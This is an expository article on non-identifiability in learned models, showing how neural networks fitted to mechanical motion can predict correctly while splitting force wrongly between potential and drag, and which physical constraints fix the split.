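# Non-identifiability in learned decompositions: when a model predicts correctly but its internal components are wrong

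## Predictions, components and identifiability

A quantity in a model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together leave only one possible value for it, and non-identifiable if different values fit the data equally well. The problem arises wherever people build models whose parts are meant to have separate meanings. For instance, a physicist who fits a law of motion may interpret one term as the force of a spring and another as air resistance. A part interpreted this way is a component, and a way of writing a prediction as a combination of components is a decomposition. A model can predict correctly even when its components are wrong, because an error in one component can cancel an error in another.

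In the simplest case, an instrument displays only the sum of two unknown numbers, a and b. If it shows 5, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit the data, but so do a = 4 and b = 1, or a = −100 and b = 105. More readings don't help, because each one is also 5. The data determine a + b but not a or b individually. Requiring both numbers to be positive limits a to values between 0 and 5 but still doesn't determine it.

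The same problem arises when the data are random. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give an example in which the data are counts from a Poisson distribution (the standard model for the number of random events in a fixed period) with mean λ₁ + λ₂. A Geiger counter next to two radioactive sources records counts of this kind. Counting for longer gives a better estimate of the total rate, but doesn't show how much each source contributes. Finding that requires covering one source or already knowing its strength.

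### Definitions

Write c for a complete set of components and Φ(c) for the predictions they give on every input under consideration. A model is then a map Φ from components to predictions. For the instrument above, c is the pair (a, b) and Φ(c) = a + b. Two sets of components c and c′ are prediction-equivalent if Φ(c) = Φ(c′), and everything equivalent to c forms the set

[c] = { c′ : Φ(c′) = Φ(c) }.

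When the display shows 5, this set is a straight line in the plane of possible pairs. We can use data to distinguish one such set from another, but not to single out a member within a set. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) makes this point for statistical models in general. The set also depends on which inputs are under consideration, because two decompositions may agree on every input in a laboratory and disagree outside it.

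The components are identifiable if c is the only member of [c]. A quantity computed from the components is identifiable if it has the same value for every member of [c]. So a + b is identifiable although a and b are not, and the data can determine some parts of a model but not others.

The data often determine a component except for changes of one kind, and the component is then "identifiable up to" those changes. *Identifiable Generative Models for Missing Not at Random Data Imputation* (2021) formally defines a model as identifiable up to a relation ~ between parameter values if two values give the same distribution of data exactly when ~ holds between them.

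Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) give an example in *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*. A cell produces a substance at rate p, and the substance decays at a rate d times its amount X. A biologist sees only a signal Y = h(X), such as the brightness of a fluorescent marker, and knows only that h always rises or always falls with X. If p is unknown, doubling p, along with X at every moment, produces the same signal as long as the new h gives for 2X the brightness that the old h gave for X. The data therefore determine p and h only up to a rescaling. They do determine d, because h affects the brightness for each amount but not the timing of changes in X, so the speed at which the signal settles still reveals the decay rate. If the biologist knows that p = 1, everything is identifiable. If there is no production, neither d nor h is identifiable.

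### Where the notion comes from

The term "identification" comes from economics. Koopmans (1949) used it in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, and Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) gave the problem a general form in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. They credited earlier work on supply and demand, on the factors behind intelligence tests and on Sewall Wright's path coefficients in biometrics, and observed that most contributors had their own field in mind. They call one fully specified account of how hidden and observed variables produce the data a "structure", and a set of such structures a "model". Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables, so even perfect knowledge of that distribution, which no finite sample provides, cannot distinguish them.

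Koopmans and Reiersol also saw that predicting a system that stays unchanged doesn't require identified components. Non-identifiability becomes a problem when part of the system changes. If a + b = 5 and an engineer halves b, the new sum is 3.5 for the pair (2, 3) and 4.5 for the pair (4, 1), and the engineer could not have known from earlier readings which to expect. Their warning that researchers should base the choice of a model on prior knowledge and perhaps simplicity, and "not on the desire for identifiability", still applies.

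Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, studied identifiability in models with finitely many numerical parameters, and later writers mostly use this version. The study notes *Rothenberg (1971)* give the definition as follows. Let f(y, α) be the probability density of data y when the parameters have the value α. Values α and α′ are observationally equivalent if f(y, α) = f(y, α′) for all y, and α₀ is identifiable if no other permitted α is equivalent to it. It is locally identifiable if some small neighbourhood around it contains no other equivalent value. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, illustrate the difference with the curve exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t). The rates are locally identifiable, but swapping them leaves the curve unchanged, so the data cannot determine which one is θ₁.

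Rothenberg also proved a test for local identifiability using the information matrix, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Under mild conditions, α₀ is locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that a small change in any direction affects the probability of the data. For n readings of a + b with noise of variance σ², the matrix is n/σ² times a two-by-two block of ones. Its determinant is zero for every n, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount does not change the probability of the data.

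Researchers have since applied identifiability well beyond statistics. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the concept from Rothenberg to ask whether a trained neural network has only one valid explanation of how it works.

### Unlimited data and finite data

A component is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it. The term goes back to *On Structural Identifiability* (1970), which examined how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal structure. A component is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it precisely enough to be useful.

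A second instrument shows the difference. The first displays a + b, and the second displays a + 1.01b. Without noise, one reading from each is enough to find b, by subtracting the first from the second and multiplying by 100. The pair (a, b) is now structurally identifiable. But if each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplying by 100 magnifies the error too, and the estimate of b has a standard deviation of about 14. If b is 3, an estimate of 17 would not be unusual. Reducing the standard deviation for b to 0.1 takes 20,000 readings from each instrument, while a single reading from the first gives a + b to that accuracy. Preston and colleagues make the general point that data can determine a combination of parameters well and the individual parameters badly.

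### Forces, potentials and drag

Mechanics offers a case with enough structure to work out completely. A body of mass m has a position x and a velocity v, the rate at which x changes. Newton's second law says that the total force F on the body equals m times its acceleration, the rate at which v changes:

dx/dt = v,  m dv/dt = F.

Some forces depend only on where the body is and come from a potential V(x), a kind of landscape over the possible positions. The force is −∇V(x), where ∇V collects the slopes of V in each direction, so the body feels a push downhill. A spring of stiffness k has V = ½kx² and force −kx. Other forces depend on how fast the body moves. Drag is the usual example: in its simplest form it is −γv, with γ a positive constant, and it always opposes the motion. Putting the two kinds together gives

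F = −∇V(x) + f(v).

The split has physical meaning. The mechanical energy of the body is E = ½m|v|² + V(x), and differentiating it with Newton's law gives dE/dt = v·f(v). The potential drops out, which is why physicists call −∇V a conservative force. With f(v) = −γv, the energy falls at the rate γ|v|², so the drag is dissipative. To predict how the body would move in a vacuum, one has to know which part of the force is drag.

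At x = 1 and v = 2, a spring with k = 2 contributes −2 to the acceleration and drag with γ = 0.5 contributes −1, in matching units. Measuring the acceleration gives only the total, −3, so the two terms can't be separated at that instant, just as a and b can't be recovered from a + b. Data from a whole motion constrain the terms more, because one can depend only on position and the other only on velocity. However, adding a constant force to one term and subtracting it from the other still leaves the total unchanged.

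### Fitting a neural network to motion

A neural ordinary differential equation, which Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, introduced, uses a neural network to compute the rate of change of a system's state and leaves the rest to a standard numerical solver. Zhu, Moss and Lio (2021), in *Modular Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, applied the idea to Newton's law with a separate network for each component of the force, for example one for V and one for the drag. Training starts from recorded motions. The solver takes the initial position and velocity of a recording and advances them in small time steps. With the simplest solver and a step of length h, each step is

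x → x + hv,  v → v + (h/m)F(x, v).

This produces a predicted path. The training error is the average squared distance between predicted and recorded positions at l sampled times:

L = (1/l) Σ |x_pred(tₙ) − x_true(tₙ)|².

The computer then calculates how a small change in each network weight would affect L, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower L, and repeats. Zhu and colleagues ran 16,000 rounds of this.

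V and f enter this procedure only through their sum, F. Two pairs of components with the same F give the solver the same number at every step, so they produce the same path and the same L. The adjustments cannot favour one pair over the other, because L does not change unless F does. Which pair the networks end up with depends on their random initial weights and on the details of the optimiser. Zhu and colleagues sometimes add a penalty to L, such as one that enforces a known law of magnetism. Because it adds an assumption, such a penalty can distinguish between components that the recorded positions cannot.

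The total force F is easier to identify than its components V and f. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, prove that a neural differential equation with no built-in knowledge is structurally identifiable if and only if the data include the full state. In mechanics the state is position and velocity, and a continuous, noise-free record of position supplies both. Such a record therefore determines F at every state the body visits. "Component" here means the function V or f, not the weights of the network that computes it, because different weights can represent exactly the same function, as Loman and Baker (2025) point out in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*.

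### Three failures that look alike

A fit can produce a wrong potential for different reasons, and in some cases the model also predicts badly. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on a particle in a spatially periodic potential. The model with the periodicity built in had a median test error of 0.71, compared with 70.0 for the model without it, which learned a potential that looked nothing like the real one. Such a failure is visible in the predictions and may be due to an unsuitable network or a stuck optimiser rather than non-identifiability. Loman and Baker guard against stuck optimisers by fitting the same data from many random starting points and keeping only fits at least as good as the true parameters achieve, which they can check because they generated the data themselves. If the functions in the remaining fits still differ, bad optimisation does not explain the difference.

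When the data do not fix the components, the prediction error does not reveal whether they are correct. Testing on fresh data of the same kind does not help, since every member of [c] passes the same tests. A profile likelihood can expose the problem. Computing one means fixing one parameter at a chosen value, refitting all the others, recording how good the best fit is, and repeating this for other values. For a + b, the profile of a is flat however much data there is, because b can offset any change in a. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) stresses that additional data cannot resolve a structural ambiguity while the measurement scheme stays the same. Resolving it requires a different measurement or a further assumption.

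A component that is identifiable but poorly estimated has a profile with a very broad peak, as b does with the two instruments above. Loman and Baker read an approximate 95% confidence interval from the values whose log-likelihood lies within about 1.92 of the maximum. More readings narrow that interval, and better-chosen readings narrow it faster. With an instrument that displays a + 2b, two readings would estimate b as precisely as 20,000 readings from each of the other two instruments. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, consider practical identifiability a harder problem than structural identifiability with experimental data, and they prefer to diagnose it with profiles rather than the information matrix. A nearly flat profile and an exactly flat one can be hard to tell apart on a computer, in which case finding out whether more data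 would ever help requires algebra on the model itself.

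## Moving a constant force between the potential and the drag

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues show that a constant force can move freely between the potential and the drag without changing the total force F. Let h be any constant vector, with one entry for each direction of space, and replace V and f by

V′(x) = V(x) + h·x,  f′(v) = f(v) + h.

The function h·x has slope h everywhere, so the new potential gives the force −∇V′ = −∇V − h. Adding the new drag gives

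F′ = −∇V(x) − h + f(v) + h = F.

The two copies of h cancel at every position and velocity, so the old and new components are prediction-equivalent. A constant that moves between components in this way is an offset. In three dimensions it has three entries, and the data don't determine any of them.

### A worked example

The earlier spring and drag act on a body of mass 1, with V = x² and f = −0.5v. With h = 3, these become V′ = x² + 3x and f′ = −0.5v + 3. The table compares the two pairs in four states.

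| State | Force from V | Drag f | Force from V′ | Drag f′ | Total for either pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, v = 2 | −2 | −1 | −5 | 2 | −3 |
| x = 1, v = −2 | −2 | 1 | −5 | 4 | −1 |
| x = 0, v = 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| x = −1.5, v = 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the true components are V and f, the altered ones are badly wrong. The altered potential V′ has its minimum at x = −1.5, although the body comes to rest at x = 0. The altered drag f′ exerts a force of 3 on a body at rest, and it adds energy at every velocity between 0 and 6, because v·f′(v) = 3v − 0.5v² is positive there.

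Moving the constant force changes neither the stiffness nor the drag coefficient. Since x² + 3x = (x + 1.5)² − 2.25, the altered potential is the same parabola in a different place. The altered drag still changes with velocity at the same rate, −0.5. The data therefore determine both numbers, and someone who needs only those can ignore the offset.

The offset matters to anyone using one component without the other. Hansen, Celledoni and Tapley (2025), in *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics*, trained a model on images of a damped pendulum and then removed the learned drag to simulate a pendulum without friction. In the spring example, a body released at x = 1 with no drag should swing between 1 and −1, but with V′ in place of V it would swing between 1 and −4. Combining V from one model with f from another would also leave an unbalanced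 constant force if the two models had different offsets.

Adding a constant c to V itself is harmless because it leaves every slope, and therefore both forces, unchanged. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, use this freedom to keep their learned potential positive, which doesn't restrict the motions they can model as long as the true potential has a lower bound. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) counts an energy function as identifiable if it is unique up to an additive constant. The term h·x, by contrast, changes the slope of V, and therefore the force from the potential, everywhere.

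### Why only a constant can move

Nothing more complicated than a constant can move between V(x) and f(v), provided that position and velocity vary independently. Gonzalez (2026), in *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery*, proves this for models of the form

dv/dt + f₁(v) + f₂(x) = F_ext(t),

where F_ext is a known external force, such as the push of a motor, and the body has mass 1. Because the unknown terms are on the left-hand side, f₁ is minus the drag and f₂ is the slope of the potential. Gonzalez and Lara (2025), in *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems*, call these functions characteristic curves, after the current–voltage curves that describe the parts of an electronic circuit. They fit each curve with its own neural network. Training compares the external force computed from the left-hand side with the measured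 one.

Suppose that two training runs, A and B, both reproduce the external force exactly. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

[f₁ᴬ(v) − f₁ᴮ(v)] + [f₂ᴬ(x) − f₂ᴮ(x)] = 0.

If the first bracket is δ₁(v) and the second is δ₂(x), then δ₁(v) = −δ₂(x) for every combination of x and v. When v varies and x stays fixed, the right-hand side doesn't change, so δ₁ can't change either. This means δ₁ is a constant C, and δ₂ is −C. The two friction curves therefore differ only by a vertical shift, and the two spring curves differ by an equal shift in the opposite direction.

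The argument also works in several dimensions, with vectors in place of numbers. The gradients of the two potentials differ by a constant vector h, so over any connected region of positions the potentials differ by h·x plus a constant c, which doesn't affect the force.

If B stands for the true curves, a perfect fit has the right shape for both components, and only their heights can be wrong. In the worked example, the total force at v = 2 is −1 when x = 0 and −3 when x = 1. The drag is the same in both states because the velocity is the same, so the spring force must be 2 lower at x = 1 than at x = 0. Comparisons like this give the difference in spring force between any two positions, but not the spring force at either one. They also need measurements at the same velocity and different positions, and one recorded motion may not supply enough of them.

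Gonzalez extends the proof to two bodies joined by a spring, each with its own friction. Each body has its own equation of motion, so there are now two free constants, C₁ and C₂. Further physical assumptions can remove them. If the spring exerts equal and opposite forces on the two bodies, as Newton's third law requires, then C₂ = −C₁. If the bodies also share a friction curve, then C₂ = C₁ as well, so both constants must be zero.

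The offset disappears as well if friction is proportional to velocity, with a strength that depends on position:

dv/dt + f₁(x)v + f₂(x) = F_ext(t).

The van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, has this form with f₁(x) = μ(x² − 1). Two perfect fits now satisfy δ₁(x)v + δ₂(x) = 0 for every x and v. Setting v = 0 gives δ₂(x) = 0 at every position. Then δ₁(x)v = 0, and any nonzero velocity gives δ₁(x) = 0, so both functions are unique. To absorb a constant force of 3, f₁ would have to contain the term 3/v, which is impossible because f₁ depends only on x.

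This form fixes the constant because friction proportional to velocity is zero at rest. It also excludes other kinds of friction, such as drag that grows with the square of the speed, so choosing it is a substantial assumption, and a low training error doesn't confirm it. Gonzalez and Lara show that both model forms may reach a low training error on the same data, but only the correct one accurately reproduces the motion in forward simulations.

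### Requiring the drag to vanish at rest

When drag depends only on velocity, one extra condition fixes the offset. The usual choice is f(0) = 0, meaning a body at rest feels no drag. If both f and f′ satisfy it, then h = f′(0) − f(0) = 0.

A continuous drag that never adds energy must vanish at rest, which gives a physical argument for this condition. Such a drag satisfies v·f(v) ≤ 0 at every velocity v. If f(0) were not zero, the drag would push a body moving very slowly in the direction of f(0) along its motion, adding energy.

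Gonzalez suggests enforcing the condition with a penalty during training, or correcting the components afterwards. The correction subtracts the drag at rest from the whole drag curve and transfers it to the potential:

f(v) = f′(v) − f′(0),  V(x) = V′(x) − f′(0)·x.

In the worked example f′(0) = 3, so the correction turns −0.5v + 3 back into −0.5v, and x² + 3x back into x². It changes no predictions and requires no retraining, but it relies on the network's output at v = 0. If the training data contain only fast motion, that output is an extrapolation, and any error in it shifts the entire drag curve and tilts the potential.

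Zhu and colleagues build the condition into the model in their experiments. They write the drag as −vD(v), where a network computes the single number D(v), so the drag is zero at v = 0 as long as D is finite. In one dimension, an offset of 3 would require D(v) = 0.5 − 3/v, which grows without limit as v approaches zero. A network could still represent this function if the data included no slow motion, so the form is effective only with data near rest. The form is more restrictive in three dimensions, because −vD(v) always points along the line of motion and cannot contain a constant sideways force at any speed. For the same reason, it cannot describe real sideways forces such as the lift on a wing.

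Seabourne and Cicirello allow sideways forces by replacing the number D with a matrix that may depend on position and velocity. They require v·Dv to be positive for every nonzero v, so that the drag always removes energy from a moving body, and they prove that every force that does this and vanishes at rest can be written in this form. Hansen and colleagues offer a simpler version in which the matrix depends only on position.

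The condition of zero drag at rest is more useful when drag depends on position, because otherwise functions of position, and not only constants, could move between the components. Seabourne and Cicirello prove that this condition makes the drag unique and the potential unique up to an additive constant. If two decompositions give the same total force, the difference between their potentials has a slope equal to the difference between their drags. At v = 0 both drags are zero, so that slope is zero at every position. The proof assumes that the applied force is known exactly for all positions, velocities and accelerations, and they warn that training on finite, noisy data may not recover the true components.

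*Variational Neural Networks for Observable Thermodynamics (V-NOTS)* (2025) shows that, without such a condition, temperature measurements may not reveal the true drag, even though friction produces heat. The model learns from positions, velocities and temperatures, and its components are the friction and an energy function G that also determines the entropy. If T is the temperature and a is any constant vector, adding T a·x to G and subtracting T a from the friction leaves the equations for both motion and temperature satisfied. The altered friction produces a different amount of heat, but the entropy computed from G changes by a·x, which compensates for the difference. The paper also develops a form in which the friction is a matrix times the velocity. This form excludes the change because it requires the friction to be zero at rest, and the altered friction is not.

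One could also fix the offset with a condition on the spring. Gonzalez and Lara require the spring force to be zero at x = 0, which leaves any constant force in the friction. Gonzalez does the same in tests on simulated systems whose true friction and spring curves both pass through zero, so either condition gives the right answer there. The two conditions give different answers if the spring is relaxed at x = 1, perhaps because the experimenter measures positions from a wall, so that the true spring force is −2x + 2. Requiring zero spring force at x = 0 then gives −2x for the spring and −0.5v + 2 for the "drag", which again pushes a body at rest.

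### Dry friction

The value at rest is harder to use for friction between dry surfaces. In the standard Coulomb model, this friction has a constant size μN and opposes the motion, so it jumps from μN to −μN as the velocity changes from negative to positive. The energy argument above assumed a continuous drag, so it doesn't fix the offset here. If we add a constant smaller than μN, the friction still opposes motion in both directions, but more strongly in one.

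Gonzalez tests a stick-slip system, in which a body on a spring alternately sticks and slides, with μN = 0.801 newtons and a spring stiffness of 1.274 newtons per metre. An offset just below 0.801 newtons would move the spring's apparent rest position by almost 0.63 metres, yet the learned friction would still remove energy at every velocity. So requiring friction to remove energy is not enough to rule out such an offset here.

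Friction on a stationary body is also not always zero. A block on a gentle slope stays in place because friction balances the pull of gravity. Seabourne and Cicirello note that their form cannot represent this sticking, because sticking requires internal states beyond the current position and velocity. For an industrial robot arm with complicated friction at low speeds, they add a term proportional to −tanh(kv) with k = 10⁶. This term is zero at rest but reaches almost its full size at tiny velocities.

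Such a steep step makes the correction after training unreliable. The network's output at v = 0 could lie anywhere on the step, and subtracting it could shift both components by as much as μN. If friction is equally strong in both directions, averaging f at v and −v gives a more reliable estimate of the constant.

Gonzalez uses this symmetry during training, with a penalty that pushes both curves towards being odd, so that reversing the velocity reverses the friction. For the stick-slip system with noisy force measurements, a penalty weight of 10 reduced the error in the friction curve from 0.046 to 0.016 and the error in the spring curve from 0.025 to 0.009. Both components improved even though the mean squared error on the training data rose slightly, from 0.017 to 0.019. Since the version without the penalty already had a condition that fixed the constant, much of the gain probably came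 from suppressing noise.

### A steady wind

Air resistance depends on the velocity of a body relative to the air. In a steady wind of velocity w, linear drag is therefore

f(v) = −γ(v − w) = −γv + γw.

The drag exerts a force of γw on a body at rest. Imposing f(0) = 0 moves this force from the drag to the potential, which becomes V(x) − γw·x.

The altered components in the worked example describe such a situation. Since −0.5v + 3 = −0.5(v − 6), f′ is exactly the drag in a wind of speed 6. V′ and f′ describe a spring relaxed at x = −1.5, with a wind that holds the body at x = 0, whereas the original V and f describe a spring relaxed at x = 0 in still air. The motions recorded in the two laboratories would be identical.

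Imposing f(0) = 0 gives V = x² and f = −0.5v in both laboratories, which is correct for the one with still air but wrong for the windy one. The error would become visible if the wind stopped, because the body would settle at x = −1.5 while the model would still predict x = 0.

Leaving every constant force in the drag would cause the opposite error for a weight hanging from a spring, where the constant force is gravity and belongs in the potential. The motion alone does not determine whether a constant force of 3 comes from gravity or from wind. The condition f(0) = 0 is therefore an assumption that whatever causes the drag is not moving. If the wind speed w is known, the condition should be f(w) = 0.

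The shape of the drag curve can sometimes be used to find the wind velocity w. Suppose the drag is −0.5|v − w|(v − w), which grows with the square of the relative speed. Its curve is flat at v = w and steepens equally on both sides. The data determine the curve's shape, so an experimenter who assumes this symmetry can find w from the flat point if the data include velocities on both sides of it. This doesn't work for linear drag, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

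Another option is to measure the airflow directly. In *Touch the Wind*, Tagliabue, Paris and colleagues (2020) did this on a small drone that should react differently to a gust and to a person pushing it. Both forces act on the drone's centre of mass, and its motion sensors cannot easily distinguish them. The team first estimated the drag at different speeds by flying the drone in circles at 1 to 5 metres per second. They then fitted it with four whisker-like sensors that bend in moving air, computed the expected drag from the measured airflow, and estimated the contact force separately. In hardware experiments, they measured relative airflow accurately up to 4 metres per second and distinguished drag from contact.

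## When whole functions or scales can move between parts

Only a constant can move between V(x) and f(v), because one depends on position alone and the other on velocity alone. Real friction often depends on both, for instance when one stretch of a track is rougher than the rest. A modeller who doesn't know its form might replace f(v) with a network G(x, v) that can represent any force:

F = −∇V(x) + G(x, v).

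Zhu and colleagues tested a model of this kind. Its potential is completely arbitrary. Take any smooth function U of position, add it to the potential, and add its slope to the extra force:

V′(x) = V(x) + U(x),  G′(x, v) = G(x, v) + ∇U(x).

The two slopes cancel, so the total force is unchanged at every position and velocity. The table lists four decompositions of the earlier spring and drag.

| Learned potential | Force from the potential | Extra force G | Total |
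|---|---|---|---|
| x² | −2x | −0.5v | −2x − 0.5v |
| 0 | 0 | −2x − 0.5v | −2x − 0.5v |
| −x² | 2x | −4x − 0.5v | −2x − 0.5v |
| 10 cos x | 10 sin x | −2x − 10 sin x − 0.5v | −2x − 0.5v |

The third potential is a hill with the body balanced on top, and the fourth has many valleys. The data determined the spring's stiffness when only an offset was free, but here they don't constrain V at all. They do determine how the extra force changes with velocity, because U doesn't depend on v. In every row, G(x, v) − G(x, 0) is −0.5v.

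Dividing G into a part along the motion, like drag, and a part at right angles to it, like a magnetic force, doesn't help if both parts may depend on position. Let v̂ be the direction of motion, a vector of length one. Any force a(x) satisfies

a = (a·v̂)v̂ + (v̂ × a) × v̂,

so the drag-like part can absorb the first term and the magnetic-like part the second. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the learned potential could then be anything, even in a model that predicts correctly, and that only prior knowledge of the forces can fix this.

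In their tests on a particle with drag and a magnetic field, the model with the unrestricted force also predicted badly, with a median error of 38.9, compared with 0.46 for a model with separate networks for the potential, the magnetic field and the drag. The unrestricted network probably needed more data or training to learn the total force. The freedom in V doesn't explain the gap, since every decomposition in the table predicts equally well.

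### Joints, mass matrices and an idle potential

Machines with several joints need a more general equation of motion. Let q be a list of coordinates, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, with velocities q̇ and accelerations q̈. Then

M(q)q̈ + c(q, q̇) + ∇V(q) = τ + Q(q, q̇).

The mass matrix M(q) generalises mass. It depends on q because, for example, an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The term c contains the centrifugal and similar effects that follow from M. On the right, τ is the force applied by motors or an experimenter, and Q is every other force, such as friction.

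Physicists derive the left-hand side from the Lagrangian, which is the kinetic energy ½q̇ᵀMq̇ minus the potential energy V. A Lagrangian neural network learns the Lagrangian from data. Later versions add a second network for Q, because the original does not model friction.

Seabourne and Cicirello point out that an unrestricted Q can make the rest of such a model irrelevant. Suppose that training sets M to the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) and V to zero. Then c is zero too, and without applied forces the equation becomes

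q̈ = Q(q, q̇).

The part labelled "potential energy" is now zero everywhere, and the extra-force network computes the entire acceleration. The model can represent exactly what a black-box network could.

Known applied forces remove some of this ambiguity. A given force accelerates a heavier body less, so recordings with known forces reveal M. V remains ambiguous because V = 0 still fits perfectly if Q − ∇V replaces Q.

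### The scale of mass, potential and drag

Without known applied forces, the motion also doesn't determine the overall scale of M, V and Q, even if Q has the right form. Multiplying all three by the same positive number λ multiplies every term of the equation by λ, which leaves the motion unchanged. For example, a body with mass 1, stiffness 2 and drag coefficient 0.5 and a body with mass 10, stiffness 20 and drag coefficient 5 both have acceleration −2x − 0.5v. For the same motion, the second body has ten times the energy and loses it ten times as fast.

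The data therefore determine the ratios k/m and γ/m but not m, k or γ. Treating the mass as known, as in the earlier sections, fixes the scale. Applying a known force also fixes it, because a force of 1 on a body at rest at x = 0 gives an acceleration of 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

This freedom can also disrupt training. Hansen and colleagues insert recorded positions into a discrete version of the equation of motion and train the networks to reduce the mismatch between its two sides. Shrinking the Lagrangian and the extra force together shrinks the mismatch, whether or not the model fits. If the Lagrangian is constant and the extra force is zero, the mismatch is zero for any recording. Hansen and colleagues describe this collapse to a constant Lagrangian as a well-known problem and add the penalty

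max(0, 10 − |det S|),

where S contains the second derivatives of the Lagrangian with respect to velocity. For a Lagrangian of the form ½mv² − V, S is simply m. The penalty then disappears once the learned mass reaches 10, whatever the real mass is. It prevents the collapse, but the scale of the learned energies comes from the number 10 and not from the data.

The penalty also doesn't force the model to use the potential. A mass of 10, a potential of zero and an extra force equal to ten times the observed acceleration would satisfy the penalty and fit the data perfectly. Hansen and colleagues' alternative form for the extra force, a position-dependent matrix multiplied by the velocity, excludes that solution because a force of this form can't reproduce a spring's force.

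Seabourne and Cicirello warn that unforced motion may leave other ambiguities, depending on the system. One arises when the mass itself may vary with position. For a single coordinate, the equation of motion is then

M(x)a + ½M′(x)v² + V′(x) = Q(x, v),

where a is the acceleration and a prime now means a slope. Let μ(x) = e^(x/10), and replace the true mass of 1 with μ, the slope 2x of the potential with 2xμ, and the drag −0.5v with μ(−0.5v + 0.05v²). Since μ′ = μ/10, the term ½M′v² equals 0.05μv² and cancels the new term in the drag. What remains is μa + 2xμ = −0.5μv, and dividing by μ gives the original motion, a = −2x − 0.5v.

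The altered drag is zero at rest and removes energy at every velocity below 10. If the recorded velocities stay below 10, neither the recordings nor those two physical requirements rule it out. Knowing that the mass is constant rules it out, and so does a set of known pushes at different positions.

### Restricting the extra force

Seabourne and Cicirello's dissipative Lagrangian neural network writes the extra force as

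Q(q, q̇) = −D(q, q̇)q̇,

where D is the matrix from the previous section, for which q̇ᵀDq̇ is positive at every nonzero velocity. Because this force vanishes at rest, the split between potential and drag is unique when the mass is known, as the previous section showed. If the applied forces are known, the mass matrix is unique too.

Suppose that two sets of components, (M, V, Q) and (M*, V*, Q*), give the same applied force τ for every combination of position, velocity and acceleration, and that Q and Q* are zero at rest.

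1. Keep q and q̇ fixed and change the acceleration by an amount a. The required force changes by Ma according to the first set and by M*a according to the second. These are equal for every a, so M* = M.
2. The term c follows from M, so it is also the same in both sets.
3. With M and c equal, the previous section's argument applies: V* and V differ by a constant, and Q* = Q.

The proof doesn't use the requirement that Q removes energy, so a force that adds energy but vanishes at rest would be just as identifiable. The requirement does keep the energy of an unforced model from growing, even in states far from the training data, so simulations don't blow up.

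Imposing the condition at rest also assumes that every unknown force on a stationary body comes from a potential. In two dimensions, a force that pushes a body around a centre, with a strength that depends only on position, has no potential and doesn't vanish at rest. The model can't represent such a force, so this violation of the assumption would cause a prediction error. The steady wind in the previous section also violates the condition, but it doesn't affect the predictions.

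Although the force Q is identifiable, the matrix D is not. At velocity (1, 0), every diagonal matrix D with diagonal entries 1 and d, in that order, gives a drag of (−1, 0) for any d > 0. An engineer should therefore not interpret the individual entries of D as friction coefficients.

The last step of the proof relies on states at rest, and a recording may contain few of them. For unforced motion, at least the common scale factor remains undetermined.

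### Results on a pendulum and a robot

Seabourne and Cicirello compared their model with three alternatives on a double pendulum, whose chaotic motion magnifies small errors, and on an industrial robot arm. For the pendulum, each model predicted five seconds of motion from a starting state. The score is the average time until the predicted angle of the lower arm was off by 180 degrees, capped at five seconds. The models learned from 445 simulated motions or, for a real pendulum, only five recorded ones. For the robot, the models predicted the torques at six joints, and the score is the share of variation in the measured torques that the predictions explained.

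| Model | Simulated pendulum (s) | Real pendulum (s) | Robot torques (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissipative Lagrangian network | 4.16 | 1.75 | 88.8 |
| Lagrangian network with unrestricted Q | 3.88 | 1.64 | 74.4 |
| Black-box network | 3.28 | 1.48 | 88.1 |
| Lagrangian network without friction | 1.59 | 1.51 | 57.5 |

The restricted model performed best in all three tests, which supports using it for prediction, especially with little data. A few of the black box's predictions for the real pendulum became unstable, which never happened with the restricted model.

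None of these scores measures whether the learned M, V and Q are right. Seabourne and Cicirello also report an energy error for the pendulum, but they compute it by applying a known energy formula to the predicted positions and velocities, so it does not test the learned energy. They knew the true components in the simulation and could have compared them with the learned ones. Because the pendulum moved without applied forces, a correct model could at best have recovered its components up to a common factor.

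Comparing the models shows that such scores are weak evidence about their components. On the simulated pendulum, the unrestricted model lasted only 0.28 seconds less than the restricted one, although its potential could have been any function. On the robot, a black box with no physical components came within 0.7 percentage points of the best score.

Predictions can still be very sensitive to a small component. In one simulation, friction was on average about 50,000 times weaker than gravity, but leaving it out of the Lagrangian network erased the network's whole advantage over the black box.

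Seabourne and Cicirello also fitted simple formulas to the robot's learned components. Replacing the networks for M and V with these formulas reduced the score from 88.8% to 88.4%, while replacing the friction network as well reduced it to 81.5%. This shows that short formulas can approximate the learned M and V, but it doesn't show that the learned V is correct, because a wrong potential can also be simple.

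Turning a robot about its vertical base doesn't raise or lower any part of it, so the true potential can't depend on that angle. Seabourne and Cicirello used this fact to leave terms out of the formula in advance, but they could also have used it to test the learned potential. They do report one error in a component, an overestimate of the dissipation where data were sparse.

### A magnetic force in the dissipative part

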